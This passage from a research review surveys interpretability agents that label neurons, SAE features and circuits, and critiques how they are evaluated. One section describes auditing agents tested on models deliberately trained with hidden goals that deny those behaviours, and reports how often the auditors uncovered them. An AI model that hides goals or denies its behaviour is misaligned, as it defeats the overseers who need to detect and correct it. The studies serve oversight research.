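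Linear Explanations still came first without SigLIP's estimates. Its lead was statistically significant over MAIA on both classifiers ($p$ = 0.001 and 0.006), but not over CLIP-Dissect ($p$ = 0.06 and 0.43). On ResNet-50, MAIA and CLIP-Dissect were fairly close, at 0.088 and 0.102, with standard errors of about 0.01 each. The ratings alone therefore don't firmly establish that MAIA's labels are worse than CLIP-Dissect's for that network, but they give no sign that MAIA's experiments improved its labels.

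Using SigLIP to select images is probably less of a problem, because the reweighting is meant to correct for it. In simulations, the guided samples gave slightly more accurate scores than random ones, even for concepts that SigLIP could barely detect.

Linear Explanations also had an advantage because it was the only one of the five methods designed to fit a neuron's full range of activations, which is what the correlation measures. MAIA's instructions are to look for whatever raises the activation. It might do better on this test with different instructions, but the researchers didn't try that.

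The researchers acknowledge that they tested only late layers of classifiers trained on ImageNet. They also caution that crowd workers aren't experts, so the study may favour simple labels over ones that require specialist knowledge, and that the workers often disagreed with each other. They think MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect might do better on SAE features, which tend to respond to one thing, making them easier to describe from their top-activating examples. Stammer and colleagues used MAIA on SAE features, so the San Diego results may not apply to their classifiers.

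### Making the agent check its answer

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* describes SAIA, a later agent from Rott Shaham's group that tests its conclusion before giving it. SAIA looks for attributes that affect how well a model recognises an object, rather than labelling neurons. For example, a classroom background helps CLIP recognise a teacher.

SAIA first runs experiments much as MAIA does. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of its backbone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes ten image prompts for the object with the attribute and ten for the object without it. An image generator creates the images, and the model under study scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA receives the results and starts another round of experiments. It can do this up to ten times, but most runs end after two to four rounds.

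In one run, SAIA concluded that a model favoured teddy bears in educational settings. The check showed that images of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis.

To test whether a dog recogniser favours poodles, SAIA would compare its scores for images of poodles with its scores for images of other dogs. If the other dogs scored just as highly, the conclusion would fail. This check is harder to pass than a comparison between poodles and buses because both groups of images contain the object being recognised.

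The group tested SAIA on 130 artificial models, knowing which attribute each one favoured. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that looks for an attribute, and gives a lower score when the attribute is missing. One recognises buses but prefers red ones. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better than the conclusions of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and backbone. They also beat the best of ten such agents, even though the researchers picked the best using the same measure as in the final comparison. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the improvement.

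However, the improvement was moderate. When GPT-4 compared conclusions with the true answer, it chose SAIA's over each alternative about 60% of the time, even for models with a strong preference.

The difference was clearer on ten more models with two attributes each. Five gave a full score only if both attributes were present, as in a wooden bench on a beach. The other five needed only one. The table gives the number of models for which each agent found both attributes, one or neither.

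| Models | Agent | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either attribute enough | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

When both attributes were necessary, the MAIA-style agent usually found one and stopped. SAIA's check can catch this mistake. If SAIA concludes only that wooden benches raise the model's score, some of the images of wooden benches will lack a beach and score low.

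The check helped much less when either attribute was enough. In that case, a conclusion about wooden benches is correct but incomplete, and the check will expose the missing attribute only if it happens to include a metal bench on a beach. The researchers suggest that SAIA tends to stop once it has found one attribute. The exact percentages mean little with five models of each kind, but the MAIA-style agent didn't find both attributes for any of the ten.

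SAIA also reported attributes that affect two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, and the researchers checked five of these on real photographs. Some effects were large. YOLOv8's average score for pedestrians was 0.49 in photographs with a crosswalk, the attribute SAIA had identified, and 0.07 in photographs without one. CLIP's preference for teachers in classrooms was much weaker, with scores of 0.25 in classrooms and 0.23 elsewhere.

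### Cost and a cheaper alternative

Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 for MAIA to label 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 in ViT, including the repeated runs. They estimated that labelling all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer on one graphics processor would take MAIA about 255 hours, compared with about an hour for Linear Explanations and about five minutes for CLIP-Dissect. SAIA's extra checks add to the expense, and a full ten-round run costs about $3.

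Sarah Schwettmann, one of MAIA's authors, has worked on a cheaper approach at Transluce. She co-founded the nonprofit, according to MIT News, and is its chief scientist, according to her MATS profile. She and Steinhardt, who had praised MAIA in MIT's announcement, co-wrote Transluce's work on labelling neurons in language models. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) objected that better descriptions often require "expensive multi-turn interactions with explainer systems". They did not name MAIA at that point, but MAIA works this way.

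Their alternative generates many descriptions for each neuron and keeps the best.

1. GPT-4o-mini receives 10 to 20 of the text excerpts that activate the neuron most and writes a description. It does this 25 times, with a different selection of excerpts each time.
2. A small model, which Transluce trained for the purpose, takes GPT-4's place in OpenAI's simulation test and scores each description.
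3. The description with the highest score wins.

For one neuron, a description about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Transluce also trained GPT-4o-mini on winning descriptions from an earlier round, so that it needed fewer attempts to write a good one.

Choi and colleagues labelled all 458,752 neurons in the main processing layers of Llama 3.1 8B for about $21,000, or $0.046 each. Labelling that many neurons with MAIA would have cost roughly $300,000 at the price Oikarinen and colleagues paid for ResNet-50. The comparison is rough because MAIA's experiments involve generating images, while Llama's neurons respond to text.

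On a sample of 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert. The expert tried about three descriptions per neuron, while the automated method tried 25, which may account for some of the gap. The model that made the predictions had also been trained on descriptions from a similar automated method. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary Llama model, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34, respectively.

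These scores have the same weakness as OpenAI's, because each comes from the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most and only five random ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions don't cover a neuron's full behaviour. In pilot tests of a tool for editing a model's neurons, they found that users also need to know which related contexts don't activate a neuron.

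## Do later interpretability agents beat one-pass labelling, and can we tell?

MAIA and SAIA study vision models, but several groups have since built similar agents for language models. These groups usually report that running experiments improves explanations. But some of them compare one first draft with several revisions, or use a score that the agent was trying to raise. In a comparison without these problems, co-authored by Rott Shaham, an agent explained the parts of language models about as well as a one-pass method.

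The term "agentic interpretability" can be confusing. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a conversation in which a model helps a person understand that model, rather than for the work of interpretability agents.

### From images to text

Experiments are easier to run on a language model, since the agent can write its own test sentences and doesn't depend on an image generator. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts from the ten text excerpts that most activate an SAE feature. GPT-5 writes four competing explanations and a test text for each one. It then reads the feature's activation on each text and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. A feature that responds to two things can get a two-part explanation.

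For example, the one-pass label for one feature on Neuronpedia, an online platform for browsing SAE features, described English contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and neither activated the feature. Its final explanation covers only "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-pass labelling on 120 features from three language models, using GPT-5 for both. Averaged over the layers they tested, SAGE's labels scored 0.59 against 0.30 when used to write new text that activates the feature, but only 0.71 against 0.64 when used to predict activations on existing text. The smaller gain is probably the better guide to accuracy, because the writing test is the one that most resembles SAGE's own experiments, and a label that is too narrow can pass it. For example, "poodle" is good enough for finding a picture that activates a dog neuron.

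### InterpAgent and the 80% problem

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) went further with InterpAgent, which can also find features to explain. Given groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish text, it looks for features that activate more on one group than on the others. It then explains a feature in a loop.

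1. A language model reads the top-activating examples and writes an explanation. This first draft is the one-pass baseline.
2. The model writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and 12 similar prompts that should not.
3. InterpAgent records the feature's activations on these prompts and scores the explanation on seven measures. Some compare activations between the two groups, while others have a language model apply or rate the explanation.
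4. The model examines the weakest scores and revises the explanation. In the main test, it did this up to four times.

The loop can help. For one feature, the first draft described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but missed that the text was in informal French. All four revisions mentioned the French.

The researchers ranked each feature's first draft against all its revisions. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the backbone, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They describe this as a consistent improvement over one-pass labelling.

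But the first draft has up to four competitors. If there are $k$ revisions, and every candidate is equally likely to win, a revision will come first with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+1} = \frac{4}{5} = 80\%.$$

The appendix breaks down the wins by revision. Each candidate would win 20% of the time if all five were equally good.

| Backbone and layer studied | Features | First draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
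|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

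One of Claude's revisions beat the first draft for 50 of 60 features, and one of Gemini's did for 238 of 300, close to the 48 and 240 expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the first draft won far more often than any single revision.

The 80% chance rate is only approximate. Revisions of the same explanation tend to resemble each other, and if all four were identical, they would all beat the first draft or all lose to it, so the chance rate would be 50%. The loop can also stop early, which leaves the first draft with fewer competitors. The win rates therefore aren't evidence that revising works, though they don't show that it's useless either. Comparing the first draft directly with the explanation InterpAgent finally returns would be much more informative, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando don't report that comparison.

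Cost is another reason to want a fairer baseline. With GPT-4o mini, the loop made 13 model calls per feature and cost 34 times as much as one-pass labelling, though still less than a cent. The same money would pay for dozens of one-pass labels, and a scoring model could pick the best, as Transluce did for Llama's neurons.

### Explaining what a feature does

InterpAgent, SAGE and MAIA mainly explain what activates a component. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that also explains how an SAE feature affects the model's output. DAFI raises the feature's activation and records which next tokens become more or less likely. It then writes a third explanation that connects the feature's inputs with its effects. For instance, a feature might activate on words about cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely".

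Both the input and output explanations passed DAFI's tests for 215 features, and the two explanations differed in meaning for 70.7% of those features. Most of the differing pairs were related. For example, one feature activates on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The researchers couldn't establish a connection for 7% of the 215, including a feature that activates on "progress" and promotes British English words such as "whilst". The exact percentages depend on judgement, since someone else might count tourism and Malibu as the same topic. Still, a label for what activates a feature is often a poor description of its effect, which supports Atkinson and Feucht's criticism of MAIA.

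DAFI's score for input explanations also improves on the test in the MAIA paper. A language model writes prompts that fit the explanation and near misses that don't. If $A$ is the fraction of fitting prompts that activate the feature, and $B$ is the fraction of near misses that don't, the score is

$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}.$$

Suppose a feature responds to all dogs, but its explanation is "poodles". Every poodle prompt activates it, so $A = 1$. If half of the near misses are about other dogs, those activate it too, so $B = 0.5$. The score then falls to 0.67, whereas the same label could look perfect in MAIA's test.

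On 100 features, DAFI's input explanations scored 91.4% and SAGE's scored 78.3%. DAFI's output explanations scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Token Change, which uses much less compute and doesn't refine its explanations. But DAFI's input explanations already scored 82.1% before any refinement, higher than SAGE's final ones. Refinement added the other 9.3 points, and some of that gain may come from selection. The agent receives its scores after each round, can try again up to ten times, and returns the best round, so even random revisions would raise the score somewhat.

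Liu and colleagues did check some of the scoring independently. A second model agreed with 87.1% of the pass-or-fail decisions on output explanations. In a sample of 40 features, two human researchers each agreed with more than 90% of the decisions on explanations connecting inputs to effects. Liu and colleagues also used DAFI's explanations to choose which features to amplify when steering a model towards a given concept, which improved steering scores by 23% compared with no selection. This is good evidence that the explanations are useful, although they didn't test whether one-pass explanations would have worked as well.

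### Agents that audit whole models

Interpretability agents can also investigate a model's behaviour as a whole. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three auditing agents, one of which uses interpretability tools alongside chat and searches of the training data. Anthropic tested this agent on a model with an implanted hidden goal, which a single agent found 13% of the time. Like MAIA, the agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

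The other two agents work from the model's behaviour. One writes tests for a specified behaviour, which distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't in 88% of runs. The other holds many conversations to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten implanted problems, though a person had to review the transcripts.

Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and training-data search were key to finding the hidden goal. It had used the same hidden-goal model while developing the agent, so the success rates may not hold for other models.

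Later tests were less favourable to the tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. Given up to ten guesses, an agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, which had another model generate varied prompts, raised this above 50%. Interpretability tools had mixed results. Activation oracles raised the success rate from 0% to 88% for one type of model that opposed AI regulation. But agents often failed to benefit from tools that did reveal relevant evidence, because they used the tools too little or couldn't tell which results mattered.

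*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Evidence from inside the model therefore does not necessarily improve an agent's conclusions, even when the agent can run experiments.

### An agent for circuits

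The speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argued that the bottleneck had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examined this problem for agents that explain circuits.

Haklay and colleagues used six circuits, which are groups of components in a network that together carry out a task. Human researchers had already analysed these circuits and grouped their components by function. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The others were MLPs, the layers that contain a language model's neurons.

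| Task | Model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out who receives something | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 |
| Work out who receives something | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Complete a year later than a given one | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 |
| Recall an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 |
| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

In the recipient task, the model has to supply a name, such as "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to the published analysis of GPT-2 Small, some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads then copy "Mary" to the end.

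The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, receives 20 prompts for a task and one component to explain. It can see which tokens a head attends to and which words the head's output favours. It can also copy the component's output from one prompt into a run on another and measure the change in the model's prediction. This goes further than MAIA, which changes only a network's inputs. After each round, the agent lists several hypotheses and designs new experiments, often with its own prompts. It made about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then groups components with similar explanations.

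For the one-pass baseline, Claude received results from the same tools on a fixed set of prompts and wrote its explanation without requesting more. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit, and Haklay and colleagues counted how often the match was correct. They also compared Claude's groups with the published groups.

Both methods came fairly close to the published analyses, and the agent did about as well as the baseline. A one-pass labeller is normally given only top-activating examples, but this one was also given results from causal experiments, which may explain why the agent did no better. The comparison therefore tests whether letting Claude choose the experiments helps, and is less informative about whether experiments help at all.

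### Problems with the published answers

Haklay and colleagues doubt that agreement with published work is a good measure, partly because the published answer may be wrong. An earlier analysis of Pythia-160M had labelled one component a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The researchers then checked 150 samples of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The head may behave more consistently on the original task, but an agent that correctly noticed the exceptions could still score lower for disagreeing with the published label.

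The box task had a similar problem. According to the published analysis, 40 of the heads fetch the correct object. But across 500 examples, 28 of the 40 gave the correct object the most attention less than half the time, and one did so only 2% of the time. Haklay, Prakash, Rott Shaham and Yonatan Belinkov had all worked on that analysis, so they were questioning their own results.

Scoring only the final answer also ignores how the agent reached it. While studying one name mover head, the agent replaced the people in the prompt with a company and a client, and concluded that the head works only for human names. The baseline couldn't run such a test. But GPT-5 only had to choose among two to seven published descriptions, so this extra detail could hardly improve the score. On the task about years, even random matching would be right about half the time.

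### Did Claude already know the answers?

Claude may also have learned the published findings during training. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the GPT-2 recipient circuit without giving it any experimental results, it correctly listed all three name mover heads by layer and number and described what they do. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. The problem would have been easy to miss, because Claude didn't mention recognising the task during its analyses and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper.

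For the box task, Claude said it didn't know the circuit but guessed a mechanism much like the published one. A good guess may score well without any useful experiments. Since the agent and the baseline both use Claude, memory and guesswork could raise both scores and hide a real difference between the two systems.

To test whether Claude was relying on memory, the researchers corrupted the experimental results for the recipient task in GPT-2. They randomly shuffled each result, for example by reassigning a head's attention weights to the wrong tokens, and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

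$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{original} + \alpha\times\text{shuffled}.$$

Both methods got substantially worse once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. If Claude were only reciting the published answer, its score should have stayed high even at $\alpha = 1$, when the results are entirely shuffled. Claude was therefore using the evidence and not relying on memory alone.

Below that level, the scores barely changed, which is harder to interpret because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or recognized the pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the recipient's name. At $\alpha = 0.7$, about 0.24 remains there, while 0.56 moves to a random token. The random token differs from prompt to prompt, but the recipient's name gets about 0.24 every time, so comparing several prompts still reveals the pattern. The experiment can't separate these explanations,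 and it covers only one of the six circuits.

### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's output very little. They swap the weights that determine where the heads attend (called KQ), then separately swap the weights that determine what information they pass on (OV). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

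$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token.

A good grouping should put heads with small distances together. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

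$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for five circuits. In the circuit for completing years, all the attention heads belong to one group, so there is no other group to compare them with.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
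| Recipient, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box contents | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both methods did better than random grouping but mostly worse than the human researchers. The agent scored higher on the two recipient circuits and the baseline scored higher on the other three. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so there is no clear winner on the new measure either.

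Higher silhouette scores tended to go with closer agreement with the published groups on four of the five circuits, but the two were almost unrelated for Pythia-160M. The published groups for object colours scored only 0.02, which could mean that the groups are poor or that swapping doesn't capture what those heads have in common.

Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve all the problems they identified. It applies only to attention heads, and it scores the groups without checking the explanations. If Claude put all the name mover heads in one group and labelled them "previous-token heads", the score would be just as high as with the correct label.
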